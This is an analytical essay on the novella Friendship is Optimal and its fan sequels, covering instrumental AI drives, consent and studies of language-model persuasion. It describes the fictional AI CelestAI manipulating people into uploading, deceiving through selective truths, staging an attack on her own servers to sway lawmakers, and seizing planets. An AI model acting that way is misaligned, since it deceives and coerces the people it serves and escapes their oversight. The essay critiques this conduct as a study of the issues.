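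The damage comes from the parts of the goal that Hanna fixed herself: the meaning of "human", the words that count as agreement, and the pony body. Learning more about people will not lead CelestAI to revise them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore explains what happens to the aliens better than what happens to Light Sparks. It also suggests that Hanna did well to make so much of the goal depend on other people's minds, and would have done better to make even more of it depend on them.

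The Eldraeverse post similarly calls the story a perfect example of what happens when an AI's makers get only the tiniest bit wrong. It also considers humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky", because most people go on existing as recognisable versions of themselves while several worse projects are under way in the background.

### Why she wants the galaxies

Fragility explains why a goal might leave somebody out, but not why an AI that runs a pony game would take other people's planets. The story draws on a second argument for that, made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

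Omohundro argued that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other computers. Its designers only wanted it to play chess, but unless they take special care, it will try to get resources without regard for anyone's safety.

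The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in 2012, the same year as the novella. He argued that an AI with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a superintelligence won't abandon a goal about ponies just because it is silly. He also argued that for most goals, a capable agent will find it useful to survive, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

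CelestAI does all of this. She improves herself, deletes the research that rivals would need, and takes all the matter she can reach. Other AIs could kill the humans she wants to satisfy and would compete with her for matter, so she has reason to remove them. Loki, the AI from Hanna's Norse game, resembles the chess robot even more closely, but the studio managed to shut it down. This shows a limit of the argument, since an AI can have a reason to seize power and still be unable to do it.

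Explaining the expansion into space requires further assumptions. According to TV Tropes, there is a theoretical maximum to how satisfied any one person can be, and CelestAI aims for it. If the number of people were fixed, she would eventually have enough hardware to keep everyone at that maximum. She would then need more matter only to create more minds or to keep existing ones running longer before the universe runs out of usable energy. Under the formula, she has reason to do both, because it adds up satisfaction over every mind that counts and over the whole of each life. She also has reason to create vast numbers of easily satisfied ponies whom no uploaded person needs. She doesn't seem to do this in the story, so her real goal may give less weight to minds that don't exist yet.

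She also has to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If she valued each year just 1% less than the year before, the value of anything she gained there would be multiplied by a fraction with more than ten thousand zeros after the decimal point, so no probe would be worth launching. Many human plans discount the future at least that steeply, so an AI could easily have a goal that never took it beyond the solar system.

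The largest assumption is that CelestAI never meets an equal. Bostrom, too, made his strongest claim about unlimited expansion for an AI with no serious rivals. On Earth, Iceman gets this from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one AI pulls ahead of everybody. In Robin Hanson's scenario, growth is spread over many competitors, and CelestAI would have had to bargain with AIs that wanted something other than ponies. Her lack of rivals in space is harder to explain. The plot depends on the aliens being helpless, but the story has several intelligent species, some of which must be older than humanity, and building AI is evidently not very difficult. It would be odd if none of them had produced a superintelligence. If CelestAI expected to meet one, she might treat weak aliens better because she might want her own ponies protected in return.

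### Did Hanna choose well?

Hanna's defence is that somebody else was about to do worse. The strength of this defence depends on what she could expect to happen if she waited.

Suppose a carefully designed AI has a value of 1, the smile AI has a value of 0, and CelestAI has a value of *c*. If Hanna waits until she can build the careful one, a bad AI arrives first with probability *p*, so waiting is worth 1 − *p*. She should go ahead with CelestAI if *c* is greater than that. A reader who thinks Equestria is 60% as good as the best future should want her to go ahead if the chance of a bad AI arriving first is above 40%. For a reader who finds Equestria nearly worthless, at 10%, that chance would have to be above 90%.

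The story gives Hanna some support on *p*, since several rival AIs appear and at least one would have been a catastrophe. But she helped create this danger. The research that CelestAI deletes to hold back rival projects is Hanna's own, and if the rivals depended on it, she could have lowered *p* years earlier by not publishing it. She also had the money to build an AI without Hasbro, so she could have raised *c* by leaving out the ponies, and it isn't obvious that this would have taken longer.

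The calculation changes again if aliens count. For the species that CelestAI destroys, the smile AI might have been better. If it had released its plague and stopped there, it would have ruined humanity but left everyone else alone. If it had gone on to spread through space, as it might have by Omohundro's argument, the aliens would have died under either AI. Hanna's choice is easy to defend for humans, but it is at best neutral for every other species except the six-limbed one that had the right sort of brain.

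According to TV Tropes, CelestAI destroys the rest of the universe because Hanna didn't think of that possibility when she wrote the limits on its behaviour. This is harder to excuse than her decision to hurry. She had already written a test for who counts, so she had every opportunity to ask what would happen to anyone who failed it. Giving those minds a very small weight would have taken almost nothing from humans. She would have needed to define a mind, and that definition could have been wrong too, but some of the aliens would probably have met it.

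## Do the people who upload really consent?

Hanna's definition of agreement goes wrong while people are still living on Earth, earlier than her definition of a human, which works well enough until CelestAI reaches other solar systems. Every human who emigrated to Equestria said yes first, so they all consented by the standard in CelestAI's programming, but a hospital or a court would reject some of those agreements.

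### The consent rule

CelestAI may not upload people or alter their minds unless they agree aloud or in writing. TV Tropes calls her definition of agreement vague and rather flexible. Saying the right words is enough, even if the speaker doesn't understand what will follow or isn't in a fit state to decide. The rule doesn't seem to set a minimum age either, since Rachel, who runs away from her abusive mother, is uploaded as a child.

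CelestAI can alter someone's mind on request, as later happens with Lars, but only if the person also wants the change at a fundamental level. Changes that come with the pony body, such as finding ponies attractive, seem to be covered by the original agreement to emigrate.

CelestAI also isn't allowed to directly coerce anyone into uploading, but she defines coercion narrowly. Under her definition, she can put people in a situation where their own choices make them more likely to upload. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, she just refers him to the definition.

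Her duty to tell the truth is narrower still. It covers only employees of Hofvarpnir, Hanna's studio, and requires only that she believe what she tells them. She can choose which facts to mention and how to describe them. She may lie to anyone else, though she rarely does. Lars, who works for the studio, therefore has a protection that David lacks.

The rule also lets CelestAI keep asking people who refuse, but anyone who agrees once can't undo it, because uploading destroys the body. If a reluctant person has a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on any given day, because of grief, drink or anger, their chance of getting through ten years without agreeing is 0.999^3650, or about 2.6%. Some people refuse more steadily than this, as the last man on Earth does, but most people who ever waver will eventually agree.

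### How CelestAI persuades David

CelestAI starts influencing David long before he agrees to anything. She controls Butterscotch, a shy unicorn, throughout their romance in the game, so he is talking to CelestAI in every conversation that makes him fonder of Butterscotch.

She then tells David why he has failed with human women. In college dating, she says, the top 70% of attractive women chase the top 30% of "alpha bad boys". She also says that people have lied to him all his life by telling him girls want a nice, sweet guy, and that he is depressed because he has only recently realized this. Iceman never indicates whether any of this is true, and the truth rule doesn't require it to be. The speech makes David's loneliness look permanent, and CelestAI can offer him a world where it would end. The shard he moves into has about 20 mares for every stallion.

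A romance scammer works in much the same way, by inventing a girlfriend to get something out of a lonely man. The big difference is that CelestAI provides a real girlfriend, by giving Butterscotch a mind of her own once David arrives. When people question her motives, CelestAI insists that her friendship is real even though it has a purpose. She has a point, since she wants David's life to go well by his own standards, but an AI that wanted something much worse for him could have said the same thing.

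### How CelestAI persuades Lars

Lars is harder to persuade because he dislikes ponies and has a good life on Earth. CelestAI first spoils that life through the emigration business, which makes him rich but leaves him little to spend the money on. TV Tropes notes that she often lets people think they are winning when they are doing what she planned.

Then, during their talk at an Equestria Experience centre, a single virtual beer gets him drunk. The story suggests that she put a lot of alcohol into his bloodstream to make him easier to manipulate. He agrees to emigrate while drunk, and his answer satisfies the rule.

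After his miserable first month as a pony, he learns that CelestAI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed being one, and that he would have refused if he had known at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change himself. She stares at him until he realises that she has. The miserable month was probably part of her plan, since he had to be unhappy enough to want the change at a fundamental level.

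### Would a doctor accept these agreements?

The *Belmont Report* (1979), in which a US government commission set out ethical principles for research on people, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Bioethicists usually add competence, the ability to make the decision.

Lars was drunk when he agreed to emigrate, and CelestAI seems to have made him drunk for that purpose. His agreement therefore fails two conditions of consent, competence and voluntariness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes Thomas Aquinas's view that violence can make an act non-voluntary, as when others drag a man along by force. Alcohol is less dramatic than force, but it also acts on the body without going through the person's reasons.

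His later request for a changed mind looks more like real consent. He is presumably sober, he knows what he is asking for, and he has worked out that CelestAI arranged for him to ask. But his only alternative is a misery that she could have spared him, in a world he can't leave. A doctor who let a patient suffer for a month to get him to request an operation would lose her licence, even if the patient fully understood the operation.

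David's case is the most difficult because he is a sober adult and nobody threatens him. The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm, so he isn't coerced in that sense. The report also warns against undue influence, which includes excessive or improper rewards, and says an ordinary inducement can become undue when the person is especially vulnerable. An immortal life with a devoted girlfriend is a very large reward, and CelestAI carefully picks out his vulnerability. But a large reward can't be enough to invalidate consent. Many of the first emigrants are dying, and nobody thinks a dying patient's strong desire to live invalidates their consent to a cure.

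What David knows matters more. He presumably understands that he will lose his body and live as a pony. He may not know how far CelestAI has been managing his feelings for Butterscotch, and he almost certainly doesn't know that she will later take apart the Earth and other inhabited planets. A person who cared about any of this would want to hear it before deciding, but the rule doesn't require CelestAI to mention it.

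Human persuaders also arrange the setting in which people choose. In one example from research ethics, a doctor is recruiting too slowly for a study, and a colleague advises him to ask patients himself instead of leaving it to his staff. The colleague suggests having a nurse show patients into his office, keeping them waiting, and sitting behind his desk in a white coat and stethoscope, because people don't like saying no to doctors. Everything the doctor then tells them may be true. Lichtenberg (2016), in a paper on nudging, describes a more respectable version. "Soft" paternalists want to help people act in their own interests by manipulating the settings in which they choose, in ways the people may or may not notice, while "hard" paternalists would sometimes use the law to force them.

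CelestAI's account of coercion makes her sound like a soft paternalist, but people who defend nudges usually add that the other option must stay easy to choose, and in the story refusing gets harder every year. The first customers who refuse can drink a beer and go home to a working society. Later ones go home to a place where the people who did the unpleasant jobs have left. CelestAI hasn't threatened any of them, but her earlier offers have made refusing much worse, so over the years the same invitation becomes less like an offer and more like a threat.

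### Does it matter that they are glad afterwards?

The best defense of CelestAI is that nearly everyone she uploads is glad afterward. Light Sparks enjoys his studies and loves Butterscotch. Hoppy Times has stopped missing his money. Rachel was too young to give valid consent to something so drastic, but it would be strange to tell her that she should have gone back to her mother. People often accept this kind of reasoning from parents, who vaccinate children without their consent and expect them to approve later.

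Being glad afterwards is a reason to think the outcome was good for the person, but it doesn't turn what they said before uploading into the consent CelestAI needs. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will has wronged him, even if the patient recovers and is grateful.

People's later gratitude is evidence that a choice helped them only if those it harmed are less likely to be grateful. Suppose a doctor persuades people to have an operation that helps half of them and harms the other half. Later, 90% of those it helped say they are glad, and so do 20% of those it harmed. When a patient says he is glad, the chance that the operation helped him rises from 50% to about 82%. Now suppose the doctor can also adjust patients' minds, so that 99% of both groups say they are glad. The chance then stays at 50%, so an outsider can't learn from a patient's gratitude whether the operation helped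 him, even though the gratitude is sincere.

CelestAI can both predict approval and produce it. Prediction alone does little to undermine that approval. A friend who plans a surprise party also relies on knowing what someone will enjoy, and the enjoyment comes from tastes the person already had. Much of David's approval is like this. He liked puzzles, games and Butterscotch before he emigrated, and he still likes them afterwards. But CelestAI changed what he finds attractive, so his approval of his love life counts for less than his approval of his magic lessons.

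Lars's approval comes mostly from after CelestAI changed his mind to suit life in Equestria. Before that, he lived as a pony with his old mind for a month and hated it. That month is better evidence of what he thought of Equestria than the contented years after the change. A defender could answer that Lars asked to be changed, so his later contentment fulfills his earlier wishes. That would be a strong answer if CelestAI hadn't also arranged for him to ask.

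According to TV Tropes, the ponies CelestAI generates for people are perfectly happy and sleep with them willingly, but the page still lists this as a variant of sex slavery because CelestAI designed each pony for a particular person's satisfaction. If sincere approval were enough for consent, there would be nothing to object to in the ponies' case, or in the case of any being built to like its position. Most readers will want a further test, such as whether the person would have agreed beforehand with all the facts and a clear head. David might pass this test, but Lars fails it because he would have refused if he had known the facts.

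Two LessWrong users who argued about Lars disagreed over whether any such test could work against a superintelligence. One said CelestAI may legitimately change a person's mind by giving him new facts or pointing out that two of his wishes conflict, because his own reasoning then leads to the person he becomes. She may not hum a tune that overwrites part of his brain. The other replied that no human mind is fully consistent, and that a persuader can use every inconsistency. A clever enough persuader could lead a person almost anywhere through small, legitimate steps, so forbidding the tune would change only the method CelestAI used.

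The second user is probably right that no rule about methods could make anyone safe from CelestAI. But a rule that fails against the cleverest manipulation can still stop the crude kind. The Eldraeverse blogger says that setting's godlike AI would also offer people friendship and ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules". Hanna could have required sobriety, full answers to questions, a second yes a month later, and an adviser outside CelestAI's control. Under those rules, Lars would probably have stayed on Earth longer, while David would probably still have emigrated, a month later than he did.

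### How persuasive are real language models?

CelestAI eventually persuades almost everyone to upload. According to TV Tropes, she could arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant, would agree. Researchers have since measured how much language models can persuade people, and have found real but far smaller effects.

One of the largest studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model set up to persuade them. The most persuasive setup moved people an average of 15.9 points further than a control group, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About two-fifths of the effect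 of a conversation remained a month later.

The study also found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but models also made more false claims in the setups that persuaded best. CelestAI's dating statistics would fit this pattern, since they are specific, sound like research and may be wrong.

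The small effect of tailoring is weak evidence against the story, in which CelestAI persuades people mostly by knowing each of them well. The models had only a few facts about each participant, while CelestAI has watched David play for months. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in an experiment where 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

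People are harder to persuade when they have nearly made a choice. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

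All these models date from early 2025 or before. Models from late 2026 are much more capable, so the figures are better read as a minimum. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. If that held, a thousand times as much would add about 5 points, though better training for persuasion could add more.

Repeated conversations wouldn't obviously close the gap either. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person 16 points, and 60% of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The total would level off at about 27 points, however many years the conversations continued. A shift that large would change the result of many elections, but it wouldn't get most people to give up their bodies.

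CelestAI can control what happens to people between conversations, an advantage that no experimenter gave a model. She reaches David through a romance that lasts as long as he keeps playing. With Lars, she first makes his money worthless. An experiment that tests a few minutes of argument with a stranger can't measure how well such control would work.

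## What did other writers do with the premise?

Writers can give CelestAI as much control over a person's life as they like, for as many years as they like. Iceman's novella is short and covers several people, so it shows only the turning points of each persuasion. Other writers picked one person and followed them for the length of a novel. Fans call the stories' shared setting the Optimalverse.

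### One AI, many authors

Iceman let others use the setting and opened a FIMFiction group for their work. TV Tropes now has separate pages for five of the resulting stories or series, and files them under recursive fan fiction, meaning fan fiction of fan fiction. The setting also has written rules, the Rules of the Optimalverse, which fill in several things the novella leaves open.

Readers cared whether new stories were consistent with the novella. When Chatoyance, already a prominent pony writer, posted the opening of her Optimalverse novel, one reader pointed out that in the novella the PonyPad, the device for playing Equestria Online, costs $50 with a monthly subscription. Another worried that she would change CelestAI's personality to suit her plot.

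Iceman seems to have had the same worry but been fairly relaxed about it, judging by an unsigned comment whose writer takes the blame for the novella's faults. Chatoyance's CelestAI might speak in a voice that Iceman wouldn't have written, but she would presumably be adapting to the new main character. The commenter also concedes that the novella should have varied her manner more from one person to the next, as Steven_Bukal had suggested when it was in draft. Iceman did insist that CelestAI satisfy values through friendship and ponies and follow her programming to its logical conclusion.

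That leaves writers free to change almost anything except her goal and how well she pursues it. Optimalverse stories therefore tend to keep the AI the same and vary the human. In three of the longer stories, the humans are a middle-aged woman who hates her job, a former soldier who refuses to upload, and an AI researcher.

### The Conversion Bureau

Fan fiction about humanity turning into ponies existed before *Friendship is Optimal*. In *The Conversion Bureau*, by Blaze, the island of Equestria appears on a future Earth that people have badly damaged. Its magic is lethal to humans. Princess Celestia, who is a goddess in this story rather than an AI, has to release a wave of magic that will restore the planet and kill everyone still human, so she opens bureaus where people can drink a serum and become ponies. According to Tropedia, a fan-written wiki, Blaze only wanted to explain why the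 Equestria of the television series has no humans.

The serum cures every disease and injury, and in several spin-offs dying people drink it to save their lives, much as the first emigrants in Iceman's novella upload to save theirs. It also makes people happier, gentler and more sociable. They keep their memories but lose any attachment to humanity as a whole. Blaze's critics objected that the story treats these changes as an improvement and barely addresses the ethics of killing everyone who refuses.

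The premise inspired many spin-offs, and their writers fought with each other over it. Many of the stories feature the same two factions, the Human Liberation Front, which hates ponies, and Ponification for Earth's Rebirth, which converts people by force when polite argument fails. Some writers took the human side. *Ten Minutes* ends with humans luring Celestia and thousands of ponies into range of a nuclear bomb. Chatoyance, who was on the other side, wrote a sequel that reversed the story's message and annoyed many of its readers.

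She had written over 800,000 words of fiction in her version of this world, according to TV Tropes' *The Chatoverse*. A corporation owned by 600 families governs her Earth's nineteen billion people, and Equestria will overwrite the whole planet within eight years. The page quotes her as saying that truly superior beings may do things that would be evil if a human did them. Both wikis are openly hostile to these stories, so they are more reliable on the plots than on what the author thinks of humanity. Still, a writer with that view of superior beings was likely to be kinder to CelestAI than most people on LessWrong.

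The Optimalverse kept the situation of *The Conversion Bureau*, but CelestAI needs each person's consent and, once she has it, leaves most of their personality alone unless they ask for something else. She also keeps all human art, whereas in Chatoyance's *Recombinant 63*, Princess Luna goes through human books and destroys most of those that show what evil people were capable of. A Conversion Bureau story can easily become a war story because each side can force the other, while an Optimalverse story has to focus much more on persuasion.

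### The printed collections

In November 2021, Ponyfeather Publishing (2021), a small press for pony fiction, announced *Badge Granted*, a printed collection of Optimalverse stories. The publisher had been interested in the novella for years, but it fell short of their 50,000-word minimum. They decided to print a volume of the setting's most important stories, and asked Iceman and the members of the FIMFiction group to name them.

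Almost all of the stories they named were novels, too long to fit together in one volume, and the publisher couldn't take on a series. The stories included *Caelum Est Conterrens* by Chatoyance, *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* by Eakin, and *Spiraling Upwards* and *All the President's Horses* by pjabrony. Iceman and the publisher considered a volume with only a few long stories, then decided to represent more authors.

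The printed anthology *Badge Granted* has fifteen works by fifteen authors and a preface by Iceman. It runs to over 700 pages and about a quarter of a million words. The works vary a lot in length, and one is a two-page poem. Another contains pages of chatroom messages that the publisher had to format one by one. The collection took two years from the first invitations to publication. Another printed anthology, of stories from a contest called Optimized World, had come out a couple of months earlier.

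These books show that the setting was still active nine years after the novella, although a reader working through the stories had already complained in 2015 that new ones had become rare. Someone who reads only *Badge Granted* will miss most of the stories that fans thought had shaped the setting.

### A player who wants to go

*Caelum Est Conterrens* (Latin for "Heaven is terrifying") is the only follow-up to the novella that Gwern Branwen names in *MLP*. The main character, Síofra Aisling, is forty-six, lives in Berlin and can't stand her coworkers there. She loves Equestria Online, and has to decide whether she understands what moving there permanently would mean and whether she can trust the AI offering it.

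The novella spends little time on how an ordinary player goes from enjoying a game to thinking about leaving the world, and one early reader praised Chatoyance for filling this gap. Chatoyance shows the change through small attentions. The game correctly pronounces Síofra's Irish name the first time, which most strangers can't do, and later CelestAI tells her to go to bed. Two readers argued about the name. One found it unnerving that a machine could say it perfectly with no hint of how it knew the pronunciation, and the other replied that games are supposed to work like that. Chatoyance seems to have wanted both reactions, because what makes CelestAI good company also shows how much she knows.

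Síofra uploads in chapter 10, and Chatoyance describes the procedure in far more physical detail than most writers would. Over ten hours, wires thinner than a blood cell grow along the branches of Síofra's brain cells and record every connection. CelestAI then freezes what remains (the narrator calls it the "empty"), shatters it to powder and sifts out the metal. She sells the powder as compost, which has an excellent reputation among gardeners.

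CelestAI discards the parts of the recorded mind that all human brains share and puts one improved version in their place, which Chatoyance calls Human.OS. Then she repairs the rest. Síofra lost half her sense of smell as a child when she crashed a bicycle down a flight of stairs. CelestAI restores it, along with whatever a lifetime of small strokes and knocks on the head had damaged. These changes go well beyond the ones Iceman describes, and Síofra doesn't seem to have approved them one by one. Few people would object to getting their sense of smell back, but if one "yes" also covers replacing the common part of a person's brain, it is hard to name a repair it wouldn't cover.

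She wakes as Lavender Rhapsody, a pony, in a bedroom in Princess Celestia's castle. Friends from the game are waiting for her, including Thunder Steed, a stallion who is in love with her. Lunch is the most intense experience of her life, and dinner is even more intense. Like much of Lavender's heaven, these tastes are something she once had and forgot. CelestAI explains that food tasted much like this when she was a small child, before she lost more than half her taste buds growing up.

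Chatoyance's larger question is what an endless life in such a place would be like. On her first day, Lavender learns that she can have foals, who will be new people rather than uploaded humans in disguise, and live to see her grandchildren. Some uploaded humans choose to be born again as foals because they had bad childhoods. When Lavender asks why anyone would want that, CelestAI answers, "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide." The answer is kind here, but CelestAI would presumably say the same about a request that horrified Lavender.

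Lavender also has a great deal of company. Most of the minds in Equestria are ones that CelestAI created, and the commonest type of shard mixes them with uploaded people. A few shards are whole cities of uploaded people, while others have only one and nobody else from Earth. (Chatoyance gives two totals for some three million shards, more than a hundred billion minds and then more than a hundred million. An average shard would be a town of about 33,000 on the higher figure and a hamlet of about 33 on the lower one.)

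At bedtime Lavender realises that she can't remember agreeing to upload. Her last clear memory is of walking past the plastic statue outside the centre. CelestAI tells her that the brain had no time to store those final minutes, and that she stated her wish in a clear, firm voice and was very brave. Lavender is touched. But the consent rule depends on what a person said, and the only witness to what Lavender said is CelestAI, the AI that the rule is supposed to restrain. In Iceman's version, CelestAI is allowed to lie to anyone who doesn't work for Hanna's studio.

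Lavender's remaining worry is whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks her a few questions about her name and her past, lets her reach the reassuring answer on her own, and sings her a lullaby. By then Lavender feels ashamed of making such a fuss.

Chatoyance clearly likes Equestria and makes the lunch appealing. The terror in the title appears mostly in small corrections. For example, as Lavender falls asleep, she thinks that CelestAI can do only good things, then corrects this to satisfying things.

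### A man who keeps saying no

Defoloce's *Always Say No* begins when only about 55,000 people are left on Earth, and CelestAI expects the number to fall to 50,000 by the end of the year. Iceman passes over this period quickly in *Friendship is Optimal*. The TV Tropes page on *Always Say No* describes a country of empty cities and feral dogs, where the survivors live by scavenging and several have gone mad.

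Greg, who served with the US Army in Afghanistan, works for CelestAI, fetching people who want to upload but can't reach a centre without help. CelestAI tells him where to find supplies, sometimes using the memories of uploaded people, and controls the power and water to make his life easier. On long drives she asks him trivia questions of exactly the right difficulty.

Greg's work is dangerous and often disgusting. His first rescue is a man drinking himself to death, whom he saves by making him vomit. In another chapter, a former investment banker believes that burning all the money he can find will help the economy recover. He knocks Greg out and ties him to a pile of cash. The banker's young daughter partly frees Greg and then dies in the fire with her father. A soldier who has spent too long in isolation throws Greg a loaded pistol and charges at him with a knife to see which of them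 will survive. Greg is furious when he learns that CelestAI sent him there to kill the man.

She has asked Greg to emigrate many times. When he wonders why she has stopped, her answer gives the story its title. Greg says, "Out here, I can still matter," and thinks of Equestria as an amusement park where nothing he did would have consequences.

TV Tropes accuses him of doublethink, with some justification. He suggests that uploading kills people, yet he believes he saves people by taking them to be uploaded, and he doesn't want to think that his own parents, who have emigrated, are dead. His position is more consistent if it is mainly about himself, because even if Equestria is good for everyone he delivers there, he would no longer be needed in it. An older survivor, General Hugo Pelwicz, understands this and warns him that being needed won't keep him going forever.

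The weakness in Greg's argument is that he matters only as long as CelestAI has a use for him. She has been developing robot ponies that can do his job. When they are ready, she tells him there will be no more missions, and he goes off to get drunk. She also tries to get him to emigrate by arranging for him to catch a deadly strain of influenza during a rescue, but by chance he doesn't. Finally, he goes on a mission despite repeated warnings that he will not survive it. CelestAI lets an explosion take off his arm and part of his leg and blind him in one eye. A robot made to look like Fluttershy, a gentle pony from the television series, then offers him one last chance to upload before he bleeds to death.

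This CelestAI is more brutal than Iceman's, but she may be making the same calculation. Suppose that Greg would otherwise refuse for the rest of his life, and that, to use invented numbers, forty more years on Earth are worth 40 points to her, while a million years in Equestria at 50 points a year are worth 50 million. Leaving him to bleed is then the better plan if the chance that he gives in is above 40 in 50 million, which is less than one in a million. The consent rule doesn't limit the danger she can let him walk into. While Greg is useful, she has a reason to protect him, because each person he brings in is worth about as much to her as he is.

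The same reasoning explains the one argument Greg wins, because someone who knows CelestAI's goal can tell which of her threats she won't carry out. She refuses to upload Lydia, a dying girl he has carried to a centre, unless he uploads too. Greg calls her bluff, and CelestAI has to give way because if Lydia died, she would lose the girl's whole life in Equestria.

Defoloce ends chapter 10 without revealing how Greg replied to the robot. By chapter 12, Greg has woken on a tropical beach in Equestria. CelestAI admits how far she went to get him there and tells him he has a martyr complex. Asked how much sincerity matters when a person agrees, this version of her says that "intent and consent need not be congruent." Greg then eats his first decent breakfast in years and bursts into tears.

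The breakfast is a better argument for emigrating than anything CelestAI says to Greg. But it leaves his point about mattering unanswered, and Defoloce devotes most of the book to that view. A reader could finish the story thinking that Greg was right to refuse and is also better off now.

### Bombs and laws

Iceman writes little about governments. In *Always Say No*, General Pelwicz tells Greg that as society collapsed, several countries launched nuclear missiles, which CelestAI diverted and disarmed. A few small warheads went off, and she kept this out of the news to prevent a panic. Another bomb hit Seattle. Nobody knows who was responsible, but Greg blames the Neo-Luddites, a violent anti-AI movement, partly because of something they did in Topeka.

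Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* tells the true story of Topeka. CelestAI wanted support for a law called the PON-E Act, so she secretly leaked the location of one of her older server farms to an anti-AI group, which destroyed it. People believed the attack had killed a huge number of uploaded minds, and their sympathy helped the bill. The wreckage also helped, because its hardware was only two or three years ahead of what humans could design, which made CelestAI look much less frightening than she was.

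Eakin's CelestAI treats a legislature much as Iceman's treats Lars. She arranges the circumstances and lets others draw the conclusion she wants, though here the subject is one that lawmakers would at least debate before voting. The episode also makes violent resistance look worse than useless, because the attackers do what she needs while believing they have hurt her. Greg never learns this and keeps citing Topeka as an example of Neo-Luddite stupidity.

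### A researcher who should have known better

David, Lars and Síofra don't know much about AI, but the main character of Skyros's *Veritas Vos Liberabit* ("the truth will set you free", 2015) is an AI researcher, Ryan Szilard. He suspects early on that Hofvarpnir is building a general intelligence, an AI that can do any kind of mental work. He shares his surname with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and spent years worrying about who would use it first.

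In the first part of Skyros's story, CelestAI is still young, so she can't simply talk Ryan into uploading at a centre, and he gets drawn into a secret conflict that involves the government. But he is depressed after the death of his wife, Amy, with whom he was very happy. By the second part he has uploaded and become Mistral, a pegasus, and Amy is back too. In *Always Say No*, CelestAI rebuilds dead people from records and the memories of those who knew them, and Defoloce leaves open whether they are really the same people. In Skyros's story, the couple gradually drift apart because, although their marriage was nearly perfect on Earth, CelestAI has made partners who suit each of them better.

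By the last chapter Mistral has married Pear Blossom, an earth pony strong enough to wrestle him to the ground, and is about to leave with her on an airship. They and their friends have designed it to carry thirty ponies on a voyage of years, to lands where nobody has heard of Celestia. Before they go, Mistral says goodbye to Crystal Seed, who seems to be the restored Amy.

Crystal Seed has asked CelestAI to improve her mind. She can hold about seventy things in working memory, while an ordinary pony or human can hold about seven. She wanted more, but CelestAI told her that beyond a certain size, a bigger memory makes a mind worse at science, because it starts to find patterns in noise and stops valuing simple theories. Crystal Seed now studies how to prove that one isn't living in a simulation. She thinks CelestAI needs to be certain of this before optimising the universe. She teleports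 instead of walking, and her friends are nearly all minds like her own.

Mistral could have the same improvements but doesn't want them. Nobody has done anything wrong, but this is probably their last conversation, even though both will live for a very long time. Skyros has found a drawback of endless life unrelated to boredom. If people can change as much as they like, for as long as they like, two friends are unlikely to stay friends unless they change in the same direction.

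On the dock, Luna raises the strongest objection to Mistral's new life. His friends say "zeppelin", but no Count Zeppelin ever lived in their world. The history of that word, like that of almost any other, soon leads back to Earth, which the ponies can't visit. Crystal Seed would call any knowledge Mistral gains on the voyage hollow for the same reason. Mistral replies that he still thinks about this sometimes, but it now feels like an abstract worry, much as he used to wonder on Earth whether he was living in a simulation.

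That is a reasonable reply about the airship, since the voyage will be difficult and he will meet ponies he doesn't know, wherever their words come from. It is less convincing about truth, the book's supposed subject. He once tried to find out what a powerful AI was doing. Now he has a settled life inside that AI, and the truth that sets him free is mostly about himself. He says he was scared of dying and never really learned "how to be an ape". He has considered having CelestAI erase his old life, but decided that it probably isn't necessary.

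Some readers felt that this dropped the better half of the story. One who enjoyed it wrote that it began with a novel premise and ended as a cookie-cutter Optimalverse tale. Another thought Skyros had made a beginner's mistake by using too many good ideas that didn't connect, and should have either cut Amy or made her the centre. A third reader addressed this critic as "pja", so the critic was probably pjabrony, who had written two of the setting's best-known novels. Skyros largely agreed that the plot moved too fast and said the story was their first long piece of fiction.

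### Accepting or refusing

The critic called *Veritas Vos Liberabit* an "emigrant's story" and grouped it with *Caelum Est Conterrens* and pjabrony's *Spiraling Upwards*. According to the critic, *Always Say No* belongs in that group too, but is also about Greg's attempts to save lives. Síofra, Greg and Ryan all end up in Equestria.

The setting almost guarantees this, so it is weaker evidence of the writers' opinions than it seems. Conversion Bureau writers could let humanity win, and even Chatoyance wrote a story in which humans destroy Equestria and keep Celestia's severed head in a box. But if an Optimalverse militia defeated CelestAI, most readers would think the author had made her stupid. A character can still refuse to upload until death, as Iceman's last man does, but then the author has nobody left to write about, whereas an uploaded character can keep having adventures indefinitely.

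Defoloce and Eakin both portray organised opposition to CelestAI as cruel or foolish. The only refusal worth admiring in either story is Greg's private decision not to upload, which is no threat to her. Defoloce respects him but gives the Neo-Luddites almost nothing in their favour. They beat an elderly prisoner who has already told them what they wanted to know, and they plan to shoot him and Greg in view of CelestAI's satellites. In Eakin's story, CelestAI dupes the saboteurs.

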